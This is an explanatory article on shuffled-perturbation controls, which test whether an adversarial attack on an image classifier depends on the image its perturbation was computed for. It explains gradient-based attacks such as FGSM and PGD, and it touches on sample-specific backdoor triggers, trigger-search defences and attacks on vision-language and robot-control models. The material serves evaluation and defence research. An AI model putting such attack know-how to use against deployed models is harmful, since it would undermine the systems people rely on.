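# Shuffled-perturbation controls: testing whether an adversarial attack depends on the image it was made for

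## Adversarial perturbations and the question the control answers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a computer vision model err. An attacker usually computes it from the model itself, and the altered image tends to look no different to a person. A shuffled-perturbation control tests whether the perturbation's effect depends on the image it was made for. The experimenter takes a set of images, each with its own perturbation, swaps the perturbations so that every image carries one computed for another image, and counts the model's errors again. The effect depends on the original pairing if most of the errors disappear after the swap, but not if the model still errs about as often.

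### Classifiers, margins and norms

A classifier is a model that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network that does this job computes a score for every label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest one. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 5.8 for "dog" and less for everything else. The network answers "cat", with a lead of 1.3 over the runner-up. This lead is the logit margin, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines, for an image x with correct label y, as

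$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the logit for label j. The margin is positive when the network is right and zero or negative when it is wrong, on the convention in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) that a tie counts as an error. It carries more information than the label does. An attack that cuts the cat's margin from 1.3 to 0.1 leaves the answer at "cat", so a count of wrong labels misses it, even though the attack very nearly succeeded.

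A computer stores an image x as a list of numbers, typically one value from 0 to 255 for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the perturbed image is x + δ. If a sum falls outside the valid range, the attacker clips it to the nearest allowed value.

A norm measures how big δ is. Two norms are common, as *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit on the maximum norm lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while a limit on the Euclidean norm also lets the attacker make larger changes to only a few pixels.

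Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set the limits at 10 for the maximum norm and 2,000 for the Euclidean norm. Each limit is about 4% of the average image's norm, which is about 250 for the maximum norm and 50,000 for the Euclidean norm. But the two limits are not interchangeable. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and changing each by 10 gives a Euclidean norm of about 3,900, almost twice the Euclidean limit.

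### How an attack finds a perturbation

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and the attack success rate is the share of images that receive it. The untargeted goal can be fairly easy to meet. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an untargeted attack can succeed by confusing two similar breeds.

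Most attacks on neural networks reuse the machinery that trained them. Training relies on a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the correct label. Engineers lower the loss by adjusting the network's internal weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

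$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss L. In a well-known example, moving each value by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, is the easiest place to see why so small a change matters. The perturbation shifts the score by w·δ, where w is the list of weights. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, choosing every sign to agree with the weights shifts the score by εmn. The maximum norm stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the shift grows with n. For example, suppose there are 150,528 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.01 and every value moves by 1. With matching signs, the score shifts by about 1,505. With random signs,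 most of the contributions cancel and the shift is typically about 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Random noise is such a poor attack because most of its contributions cancel.

Stronger attacks take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set of allowed perturbations around one image and search it for the highest loss by projected gradient descent. The attacker

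1. starts from a random point inside the allowed set;
2. computes the gradient at the current version of the image;
3. moves every value a short distance in the direction that raises the loss;
4. pulls the result back inside the allowed set if it has strayed out, and returns to step 2.

In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label instead of the correct one and changes the image to lower it. The same image can have many different adversarial perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search many times around one image, the runs reached similar losses but found different perturbations, with angles between them close to 90 degrees.

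Each of these searches produces an image-dependent perturbation, which the attacker computes for one particular image. A universal perturbation is a single δ computed to fool the model on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues formally define it as one that stays within a norm limit and changes the predicted label of a randomly drawn image with at least some chosen probability. Either kind can be targeted or untargeted, and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) sets out the four combinations.

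These definitions describe how the attacker made the pattern but don't specify its effect on other images. A pattern made for one image with a gradient step may also work on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write of the "intrinsic dependence on datapoints" of ordinary perturbations, meaning that each new image requires a new computation. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that perturbations "generalize across different clean examples" because the direction of the change matters more than the starting point. Both claims can be true, since a perturbation computed for one image can still affect others.

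### Three sources of fooling

Suppose an attack has a fooling rate of 95% on a matched batch, meaning a thousand images that each carry the perturbation made for them. An attack could reach that rate in at least three ways.

One possible explanation for the model's error is general damage, meaning that the perturbation spoils the image much as blur or static would and leaves the model less information to use. The same concern arises with human observers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested people on perturbed photographs and included a control condition because a drop in accuracy "could just be because the perturbations degrade the image quality".

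Another possibility is that the perturbation is a universal pattern, which exploits a real weakness that the model has on nearly every image. One perturbation might then have been enough, instead of the thousand the attacker computed.

The remaining possibility is an image-specific pattern, which works only in combination with the image it was computed for.

The matched batch comes out at 95% in all three cases, and real attacks may well combine them. Telling the cases apart takes further comparisons, and *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a full set. The models it tests classify small patches of tissue on microscope slides. Random noise under the same limit as the universal perturbation had a negligible effect, so general damage from a change of that size explains very little. Perturbations computed for individual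 patches cut accuracy from 97.37% to zero on those patches but left it at 95.00% on patches that the attack had not seen. A single universal perturbation cut accuracy on unseen patches to 12.27%.

So the model had a universal weakness, but the patch-by-patch attack mostly did not use it. Finding a universal perturbation for a model therefore does not show how an image-dependent attack on the same model works. The comparison is imperfect because the unseen patches were different images from the attacked ones, and the universal perturbation was made with a different objective, which was to disrupt the model's internal features instead of raising the classification loss.

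### The shuffled batch

A shuffled batch keeps the images and the perturbations the same and changes only which image gets which perturbation. For example, suppose an attack computes a perturbation for each of three photographs, showing a cat, a truck and an owl. In the matched batch, each photograph has its own perturbation, and the model gets all three wrong. In the shuffled batch, the cat gets the truck's perturbation, the truck gets the owl's and the owl gets the cat's. In the first of these pairs, the truck is the donor and the cat is the recipient. If the model now labels all three correctly, the attack needed the original pairing. If it still gets all three wrong, the attack did not need that pairing, and the errors come from either general damage to the images or a universal pattern. A noise batch, in which the same photographs have random noise of the same size as the perturbations,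 helps distinguish these two causes.

| If the fooling comes from | Matched batch | Shuffled batch | Noise batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| general damage | high | high | high |
| a universal pattern | high | high | low |
| an image-specific pattern | high | low | low |

The table is idealised, because a perturbation with visible stripes or edges might spoil an image in ways that noise of the same size would not.

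The practice has no settled name, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it gives a label of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Some attacks give each image its own trigger, and their designers check whether a trigger still works on a different image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, call this a cross-trigger test. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, use the term "inconsistent triggers", and *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) uses "trigger exclusivity". Outside backdoor research, the idea is sometimes described rather than named, as with the "adversarial perturbation computed for a randomly picked sample" that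 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues included among their comparisons. Terms for the basic distinction also vary. *Dual-Flow* (2025), for instance, refers to "instance-specific" and "instance-agnostic" attacks, while other papers refer to image-dependent and universal perturbations.

### Why the answer matters

Whether a perturbation depends on its image determines how much work an attacker must do for each new image and how much the attacker has to know. To make an image-specific perturbation, the attacker needs the image in advance, usually needs access to the model, and has to run a new computation each time. A perturbation that still works after shuffling can be applied to images the attacker has never seen. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose tissue sample will be analyzed by a diagnostic model. The attacker would need an exact digital copy of a patch to use a perturbation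 specific to it, but could use their universal perturbation, which took about 13 minutes to compute from 900 patches, without knowing anything about the patient.

A backdoor trigger that works on every image gives defenders a single pattern to search for. Several defences look for one pattern that pushes all clean images towards the same label, then confirm the result by adding the pattern to more clean images. Nguyen and Tran call the fixed trigger an "Achilles heel" for this reason, and Li and colleagues argue that the main defences of the time all relied on the trigger being fixed. If each trigger works only on the image it was made for, this search has no single pattern to find.

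The answer also helps show how far a model's weak directions agree from image to image. In a linear model with two labels, the gradient points the same way at every image with the same correct label, so a one-step perturbation made for one cat is identical to one made for any other cat, and shuffling among cats would change nothing. Deep networks are not linear, so the agreement has to be measured. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reason that if the boundaries between labels ran in unrelated directions around different images, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the model. They estimate that random noise needs a Euclidean norm of roughly 20,000 to fool the model on most images, whereas their universal perturbation had a norm of 2,000.

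*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports a weaker effect of the same sort, in which a single pattern made a detector accept about 35% of synthetic images as real. Perturbations optimised for each image were more effective, but the paper still interprets the result as evidence of "shared vulnerability directions". Both results come from patterns optimised to work on many images at once. Shuffling a batch tests whether perturbations optimised for individual images also work on other images.

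## How a shuffled control batch is built and scored

The control needs no new attack. An experimenter with n test images and a working attack already has everything required, and the procedure is:

1. Run the attack on each image $x_i$ and save the perturbation $\delta_i$.
2. Choose a re-pairing that gives every image i a donor j, with no image left on its own perturbation.
3. Add the donor's perturbation to get $x_i + \delta_j$.
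4. Clip any value that falls outside the valid pixel range.
5. Put the model in evaluation mode and run it on the clean, noise, shuffled and matched batches.
6. Count the errors in each batch and record the logit margin of every image.

Several of these steps can go wrong without any visible sign. Clipping affects some images more than others, because a perturbation that brightens a patch does nothing where the recipient is already pure white. An attack can allow for this on its own image. For example, *SPIN* (2026), which perturbs photographs to disrupt editing by an image generator, takes 20 gradient steps and clips the photograph after each one. A shuffled perturbation has not been adjusted to its recipient in this way, so clipping may shrink it more. The experimenter should therefore measure the norm again after clipping, in both batches.

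Evaluation mode matters because some layers of a neural network work differently during training. Batch normalisation rescales an image's internal values using averages over the whole batch in training, but uses stored averages in evaluation mode. In training mode, an image's score therefore depends partly on the other images in its batch. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, would also add noise, as would random cropping or flipping of the input. Some models' outputs vary randomly even in normal use, so *SPIN* uses the same instruction, random seed and sampling settings for the clean and perturbed versions of a photograph.

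The clean batch should pass through the same code as the others, with a perturbation of zero. *RefCloth* (2026), a paper on adversarial tablecloths that disrupt robot-control models, shows why in its re-examination of an attack that puts an adversarial texture on a bowl. Any new texture changes how the bowl looks, even one with no perturbation. One model succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the original bowl, 154 with the re-textured but unperturbed bowl and 151 with the adversarial bowl. A second model succeeded in 159, 159 and 158 trials, in the same order. Optimising the texture had almost no effect on either model, but this would have been hard to distinguish from the effect of re-texturing without the unperturbed bowl.

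The noise batch has to match the perturbations in size on more than one norm. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on the same images, with the sum of all pixel changes matched almost exactly. The largest single change was typically 0.0157 in one version and 0.4569 in the other. Noise matched only on the sum could therefore make small changes across the whole image while the perturbation makes large changes to a few pixels. *RefCloth* matches its random textures on the root-mean-square change, the largest change and, to within 3.8%, how much neighbouring pixels differ.

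### Images left on their own perturbation

If step 2 simply puts the list of perturbations in random order, some of them often stay where they were. An image that still carries its own perturbation after the shuffle is called a fixed point, the mathematical term for an item that stays in place.

A random shuffle of n items leaves any given item in place with probability $(n-1)!/n! = 1/n$, because $(n-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders keep it there (*k-Anonymity by Partitions Maximizes Perfect Matchings*, 2026). The expected number of fixed points, or items left in place, is therefore exactly one for any batch size. Diaconis, Fulman and Guralnick (2007), in *On fixed points of permutations*, trace the full distribution to a theorem that Montmort proved in 1708. For all but very small batches, about 37% of random orders have no fixed point, another 37% have exactly one and the remaining 26%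 have two or more.

The one leftover image pulls the shuffled result towards the matched result. If M is the error rate in the matched batch and S is the true error rate with other images' perturbations, a plain random order gives, on average,

$$S' = S + \frac{M - S}{n}$$

With M = 95%, S = 30% and n = 8, the measured rate is 30 + 65/8, or about 38%. With n = 1,000, it is 30.07%, which is too close to S for the difference to be noticeable.

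Here n is the number of images shuffled together, which may be much smaller than the test set. Code usually handles images in small batches, and shuffling within each batch is natural. A test set of 10,000 images in batches of eight then has about 1,250 fixed points, and the measured rate is still 38%. If the last batch contains a single image, that image has no other donor. An experimenter who finds the mistake later can drop the affected images if the code saved the pairings. Otherwise, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate, $S = (nS' - M)/(n-1)$.

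It is better to use a derangement, an order that leaves no item in its original place. The simplest method is to reshuffle until one turns up. *AudioJev* (2026) does this to change the order of answer options when training an audio model. About 37% of random orders are derangements, so this takes 2.7 attempts on average. *Efficient generation of random derangements with the expected distribution of cycle lengths* (Mendonça, 2018) describes several faster methods. One goes down the list and gives each item a random unused place other than its own, which fails only if the last item's own place is the only one left. With 64 items, about 98.5% of attempts succeeded. Another, Sattolo's algorithm, arranges all the items in one random loop, so that each image takes its perturbation from the next image in the loop. Only about 4% of the derangements of 64 items are single loops, but this does no harm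 here, because each image is still equally likely to get its perturbation from any of the others.

An experimenter who shuffles more than once should start each new shuffle from the original pairing. Mendonça notes that derangements do not form a group. In particular, one derangement followed by another may not be a derangement. For example, swapping neighbours twice returns every perturbation to its own image.

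A cyclic shift is simpler still. Each image gets the next image's perturbation, and the last image gets the first's. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) tests backdoor triggers with this rule. If the batch has at least two images, no image keeps its own perturbation, and anyone can reproduce the shift without a random seed.

Many image collections are stored in one folder per class, and software often reads them folder by folder, which leaves the images sorted by class. If the 10,000 ImageNet test images that Li and colleagues used, 50 in each of 200 classes, were in class order, a shift by one place would give 49 of every 50 images a donor from their own class, compared with about one in 200 if donors were chosen at random. A shift on sorted data is therefore, in effect, a test with same-class donors. Putting the images in random order before shifting avoids this.

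### Choosing the donors

Using only donors from the recipient's class can be a useful test, but the shuffled rate can change a great deal with the choice of donor. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a perturbation causes an error on 75% of other images in the donor's class but only 25% of images in other classes. Random donors from the whole set would then give a shuffled rate of 30%, since about one donor in ten shares the recipient's class. The same attack on the same model could be reported at 75% with same-class donors, 30% with random donors, or 25% with donors from other classes.

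| Donor | What the comparison with the matched batch tests |
|---|---|
| any other image | whether the perturbation works better on its own image than on a typical image in this test set |
| another image of the same class | whether it needs this particular image, or only an image of this class |
| an image of a different class | whether any of the effect carries over to other classes |
| an image attacked with the same target label | whether the push towards that label needs its original image |

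Same-class donors give the strictest test of whether an attack depends on the individual image, because they preserve anything the attack exploits about the class as a whole. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports such class-wide patterns, with fooling rates of 34% to 51% on several ImageNet networks, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) mention in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that attackers can also build universal perturbations to fool only some classes. A class-specific perturbation might fail on every donor-recipient pair from different classes and still work on any image in the class it was built for. An experimenter who saw only the different-class result could easily mistake the perturbation for an image-specific one.

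The same issue comes up in research that compares images without swapping perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measures how far a vision-language model's internal representation of a picture moves when text is added on top. The average shift was about 0.177, while the average distance between randomly chosen pictures was 0.228. The paper notes that pictures from the same category would be closer together, so the shift would look larger by comparison.

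If all the perturbations in a targeted attack aim at one label, any image can be a donor, but the experimenter should exclude recipients that truly belong to that label, because a correct classification would count as a successful attack. If each image has its own target, a perturbation keeps its target when it is moved to another image. The experimenter can then either swap perturbations only among images with the same target or score each recipient against its donor's target. The second method requires excluding pairs in which the donor's target is the recipient's correct label. A similar problem can occur in untargeted attacks, where a perturbation made for a cat may push images towards "dog" and so leave a photograph of a dog correctly classified. This is one reason why labels matter in choosing donors.

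It helps to use each perturbation exactly once, whichever donors the experimenter chooses. The matched and shuffled batches then contain the same perturbations, so a difference between them cannot come from having drawn a weaker set. Li and colleagues instead drew another test image at random as the donor for each recipient. This tests the same thing on average, but some perturbations get several recipients and others get none. In a test set of 10,000, about 3,700 perturbations would never be used.

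### Crossing every image with every perturbation

A shuffle tries one donor for each image. With enough computing time, the experimenter can try them all, adding each of the n perturbations to each of the n images. For recipient i and donor j, the change in margin is

$$\Delta_{ij} = m(x_i + \delta_j) - m(x_i)$$

A negative number means the perturbation brought the model closer to an error or made an existing error worse. Here is an invented example with four photographs.

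| Recipient | cat's perturbation | truck's perturbation | owl's perturbation | boat's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | **−6.0** | −1.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| truck | −0.5 | **−5.0** | −1.0 | −3.5 |
| owl | −3.0 | −0.5 | **−7.0** | −1.0 |
| boat | −1.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 | **−6.0** |

The bold diagonal is the matched batch, with a mean of −6.0. The other twelve cells have a mean of −1.5. The pairing effect, the part of the attack's effect lost when the perturbations are applied to other images, is therefore 4.5 of the 6.0 points of margin, or three quarters.

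The full table also shows that the remaining quarter comes mostly from swapping perturbations within two groups, animals and vehicles. The cat's perturbation lowers the owl's margin by 3.0 but barely affects the vehicles, and the truck's and boat's perturbations each work fairly well on the other vehicle. The off-diagonal mean of −1.5 doesn't show this pattern, and a single shuffle could miss or exaggerate it. If each image takes the perturbation from the next column, the mean change is −1.0. A shift of two columns pairs cat with owl and truck with boat, and gives −3.25. A shift of three gives −0.25. Together the three shifts cover every off-diagonal cell once, so their average is also −1.5.

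Comparing the diagonal with the rest of the table controls for differences in how easily images are fooled and how strong perturbations are. Suppose each cell is the sum of a vulnerability $a_i$ for the image, a strength $b_j$ for the perturbation and, only on the diagonal, a bonus $p_i$ for the right pairing. The diagonal mean is then $\bar a + \bar b + \bar p$. Every image and every perturbation appears equally often off the diagonal, so the mean there is $\bar a + \bar b$, and the difference between the two means is the average bonus $\bar p$. The same cancellation works for a single derangement. Real tables don't fit this model exactly, as the animal and vehicle groups show, and the average over all off-diagonal cells is then a safer summary than any one shuffle.

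Testing every perturbation on every image takes $n^2$ runs of the model but no further attacks. For 100 images that is 10,000 runs, which is trivial for most classifiers. A random subset or a few dozen repeated shuffles make more sense for 10,000 images, which would need 100 million runs.

### Splitting the error rate

Experimenters report error rates more often than margins, and comparing the rates on the four batches gives a simple way to split up the errors. For example, a model might misclassify 5% of the clean images, 7% of the noise batch, 30% of the shuffled batch and 95% of the matched batch.

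| Part of the matched error rate | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| errors the model makes anyway | 5 | 5 |
| general damage | 7 − 5 | 2 |
| image-independent effect | 30 − 7 | 23 |
| pairing effect | 95 − 30 | 65 |

The attack adds 90 points of error, and 65 of them, or 72%, depend on the pairing. With a plain random order in batches of eight, the shuffled rate would have been 38%, and about eight points would have moved from the last row to the one above.

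The batches have to be scored by error rate. A fooling rate counts changed labels, so it is always zero for the clean batch, however many of the model's answers are wrong. The two measures can differ considerably when a change is mild. *Same Answer, Different Representations* shifted pictures slightly sideways or up and down and compared a model's answers in 27,944 cases. A right answer became wrong in 694 cases and a wrong answer became right in 618, so the error rate rose by only 0.3 points, although 4.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. For the same reason, the 10% fooling rate that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for random noise with a Euclidean norm of 2,000 doesn't mean that the noise raised the error rate by ten points.

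The split also applies to the total error rate, not to individual images. The model may get an image wrong in the noise batch but right in the shuffled one. The 65 points measure what the correct pairing adds to all the other effects. An image-specific pattern acting alone might fool more images than that, including some that the shuffled perturbations already fool. A part of the split can also be negative. If the noise batch had an error rate of 35%, the image-independent effect would be −5 points, which would suggest that the noise does a kind of damage that the perturbations do not.

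The choice of images also affects the result. Some studies, such as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, keep only the images on which the attack succeeded. This suits that paper's purpose of comparing the shapes of successful perturbations. In a shuffled control, however, it would fix the matched rate at 100% but not fix the shuffled rate, so part of the gap between them would come from the selection. Excluding images that the model already misclassifies when clean is safer, because that rule does not depend on how any perturbation performed.

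### Why margins are needed as well as rates

Because an error rate ignores the size of each margin, it can make a small difference between two batches look enormous.

Suppose every clean image has a margin between 4 and 5. The matched perturbations lower each margin by 5, to between −1 and 0, so the model gets every image wrong. The shuffled perturbations lower each margin by 4, to between 0 and 1, so the model gets every image right. The error rates are 100% and 0%, so under the split the whole attack would count as dependent on the pairing. Yet the perturbations still lowered the margins by four fifths as much on images they weren't made for. A slightly larger norm limit would probably have brought both error rates to 100%.

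The opposite mistake happens when the attack is much stronger than it needs to be. If the clean margins lie between 1 and 2, and the matched perturbations lower them by 20 and the shuffled ones by 4, then both batches have an error rate of 100%. The error rates show no pairing effect, although the shuffled perturbations lower the margins by 80% less than the matched ones.

So the average change in margin should appear beside each rate, ideally with its spread. Logits have no fixed scale, so a drop of 5 may be large in one network and small in another. Dividing the shuffled drop by the matched drop gives a ratio that can be compared across models. This ratio is 0.8 in the first example, 0.2 in the second and 0.25 in the table of four photographs.

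Another remedy is to repeat the measurement at several perturbation sizes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiplied each perturbation by a constant to reach a chosen Euclidean norm, then plotted the fooling rate against the norm. If an experimenter does the same with matched and shuffled perturbations and the two curves lie close together, the pairing makes little difference to strength, even if the rates are far apart at one norm. For large changes of size, scaling only approximates rerunning the attack at the new limit, which might produce a different pattern.

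Zhang and colleagues use all the logits instead of the top two. They run the network on the clean image, the perturbation alone and the two added together, then calculate how closely the combined logits correlate with each of the separate sets. With a targeted universal perturbation, the combined logits correlated closely with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the image. With an image-dependent perturbation, they still correlated mostly with those of the image, even though the label was wrong. They conclude that image-dependent perturbations "form concrete features only in combination with the image". If so, the error rate in a shuffled batch should be low. But their main analysis uses one photograph and one network, and a perturbation that acts like noise when fed to the network alone could still have some effect on other photographs, which only the swap tests directly.

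### How much the result could vary by chance

The matched and shuffled batches contain the same images, so they should be compared image by image. For error rates, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the images that are misclassified in one batch but not the other. If the pairing of images with perturbations made no difference, each of these images would be equally likely to be misclassified in either batch.

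Suppose the model gets 190 of 200 images wrong in the matched batch and 184 wrong in the shuffled batch. It gets eight images wrong only with their own perturbation and two wrong only with the donor's. Ten fair coin tosses would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so the gap of six images is weak evidence of a pairing effect.

*RefCloth* compares its conditions on identical tasks with identical starting positions. In one comparison, 21 trials favored one condition and none favored the other. Fair coin tosses would produce a result this one-sided with probability $2/2^{21}$, or about one in a million. The paper makes four such comparisons and applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Multiplying by four gives the published value of 0.0000038. A shuffled control with several donor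 rules, models or norm limits needs the same kind of correction, because with enough comparisons one of them is likely to look significant by chance.

When the rates are 95% and 30%, it is hardly in doubt that the difference is real, so an interval for its size is more informative than a test. The bootstrap produces this interval by drawing a new set of images from the old one, allowing duplicates, recalculating the difference, and repeating the process thousands of times. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports paired differences with bootstrap intervals. The method works equally well for margins.

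The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, as the three shifts of the four photographs showed. Averaging over repeated shuffles with different donors reduces this effect. Published controls vary a lot in how many repeats they use. *RefCloth* uses three random textures. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which alters a model's internal states instead of images, compares each real change with 32 random ones but only one shuffled one. It can therefore show how much the random control varies, but not whether another shuffle would have given a different answer in any one case. It is unusually strict about size, however, and excludes any case in which a control's norm differs from that of the real change at the precision of the stored numbers.

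Repeated shuffles do not make the test set larger. Fifty shuffles of 200 images give 10,000 results. If the error rate is 30% and these results were independent, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. For 200 independent results, it would be 3.2 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between, because every shuffle reuses the same 200 images and 200 perturbations. A perturbation that works on nearly every image will cause errors in nearly all fifty shuffles, and a very fragile image will be misclassified in nearly all of them. More shuffles bring the average closer to the off-diagonal mean for these 200 images, but they add no information about how the attack would behave on a new sample.

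The bootstrap should resample images instead of individual results. Each time it picks an image, it should include that image's row and column of the full table, which hold the results of every perturbation applied to the image and of the image's own perturbation applied to others. Since the bootstrap allows repeats, it sometimes picks the same image twice, and one copy then appears to be a donor for the other. Those cells are matched pairs and should be left out, because they would bring back the fixed points that the experimenter removed.

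If the pairing is irrelevant, the matched arrangement is just one of the $n!$ possible orders and should not stand out among them. To test this, the experimenter can calculate the average margin change for many random orders, including those with fixed points, and count how many lower the margins at least as much as the matched order. The table of four photographs has 24 possible orders, and the matched one lowers the margins most, with an average change of −6.0. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 24, or about 4%. That is the smallest probability four images can give, but eight images have 40,320 orders and can give a much smaller one.

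## What it means for an attack to depend on image content

If the error rate is 95% in the matched batch and 8% in the shuffled one, the perturbations depend on something that their own images have and most other images lack. This could be called "image content", but that phrase covers at least five different things, and moving a perturbation to an unrelated image removes all five at once.

### Five kinds of dependence

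A perturbation's effect may depend only on the image's label. A perturbation that pushes the model away from "cat" would then work on any photograph of a cat, and an attacker who knew the label could choose it without seeing the photograph.

An attack may depend on exact pixel alignment. For example, a dark line that the perturbation adds along the edge of a cat's ear might matter only if it falls on that edge, or only if it is at a certain position in the network's input.

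An attack could also depend on the model's local gradient at the image, which gives the direction in which a small change lowers the margin fastest. This gradient depends on the model as much as on the image. Two photographs can have very different gradients even if they look alike to a person, and similar gradients even if they look nothing alike.

Low-level texture or contrast can also matter. A perturbation that flattens stripes needs a striped surface, which could be a tiger or a deckchair.

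Finally, the effect could depend on what the picture shows, which is probably what most people have in mind. The perturbation would then work on other pictures of the same thing, even from a different angle or in different light.

| If the effect depends on | it should carry over to |
|---|---|
| the label | any image with the same correct label |
| exact pixel alignment | an image with the same edges in the same places, such as the next frame from a fixed camera |
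| the local gradient | any image where the model's gradient points in a similar direction, whatever it shows |
| texture or contrast | an image with a similar surface |
| what the picture shows | another picture of the same thing |

The five overlap considerably. For example, an attack that follows the gradient can only exploit a label or a texture if the gradient reflects it. But the five lead to different predictions, and a shuffle with random donors doesn't test any of them separately. Using donors from the recipient's class instead keeps the label the same and changes most of the rest.

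Texture and contrast may also make an image resistant to anything added to it. Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and the logits for the sum correlated more closely with one photograph's logits than with the other's (0.74 against 0.27 on average). The experiment doesn't show what made one photograph dominate, though strong contrast is an obvious candidate. The pairing effect on margins already allows for images that are harder to fool, so texture adds to it only if a perturbation suits the texture of the image it was made for.

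### How far gradients agree from image to image

For small perturbations, a simple approximation predicts the result of a shuffle. If the margin changes at a steady rate around recipient i, then adding donor j's perturbation changes it by

$$m(x_i + \delta_j) - m(x_i) \approx \nabla m(x_i) \cdot \delta_j$$

This is the linear model's w·δ with the recipient's gradient in place of the weights. Because the attacker built δ from the donor's gradient, the effect of the shuffled perturbation depends on how closely the two gradients align.

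With a limit ε on the Euclidean norm, the best one-step perturbation for the donor points directly against its gradient. The margin of the recipient then changes by

$$-\epsilon \, \|\nabla m(x_i)\| \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The recipient's own perturbation would give the same expression with a cosine of 1. The ratio of the shuffled drop to the matched drop is therefore the cosine itself. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the donor's perturbation makes the recipient safer.

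With a limit on the maximum norm, the perturbation keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so its effect depends on how many of the donor's signs match the recipient's. In the earlier linear example, matching signs shifted the score by about 1,505 and random signs by about 4. If 60% of the signs match, the shift is 301. If only 51% match, the shift is still about 30, nearly eight times the effect of noise. So a shuffled batch can do measurably better than the noise batch even when the gradients look almost unrelated, at least when measured by margins.

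Most published measurements compare two models on one image rather than two images on one model, but the same approximation applies. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the cosine between the gradients of pairs of models that classify handwritten digits. When the cosine was higher, the perturbations that worked against the two models were more similar. The paper calls the cosine only a relative measure, because the effect also depends on the size of the target model's gradients. In a shuffle, it is therefore hard to fool the model on a recipient image with a small gradient, whichever donor the perturbation comes from.

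The size of the perturbation also affects how often an attack made for one model fools another. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this with computer models of the fly's visual system. Gradients agreed better among the fly models (a mean cosine of 0.14) than among ordinary networks of matching size (−0.08). When all perturbations had the same size limit, those made for one fly model fooled another 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary networks. When the size was set separately for each source model, the fly models had the lower rate, 15% compared with 29%. The figures for ordinary networks rest on only 24 outcomes, so the paper treats them as descriptive.

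Differences in perturbation size can also make a shuffled control misleading. Suppose an attack gives every image the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and the gradients at all the images point in the same direction. The error rate is 100% when each image gets its own perturbation. After a shuffle, about half of the images get a smaller perturbation than they need, so the error rate falls to about 50%. The perturbations differ only in size, but the drop could be misread as showing that half of the attack depends on image content. Rescaling all the perturbations to the same norm before the shuffle removes this effect.

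Gradients from different images sometimes agree well enough for one pattern to work on many images. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) built fairly effective universal perturbations from the derivatives of a network's internal features at a small number of images. But gradients can disagree even within a single picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studied attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The attack used a different crop of the same picture at each step, and the similarity between gradients at successive steps was close to zero. It rose to about 0.2 in a version that averaged over several crops at each step. A perturbation can therefore depend heavily on the local gradient without depending much on what the picture shows.

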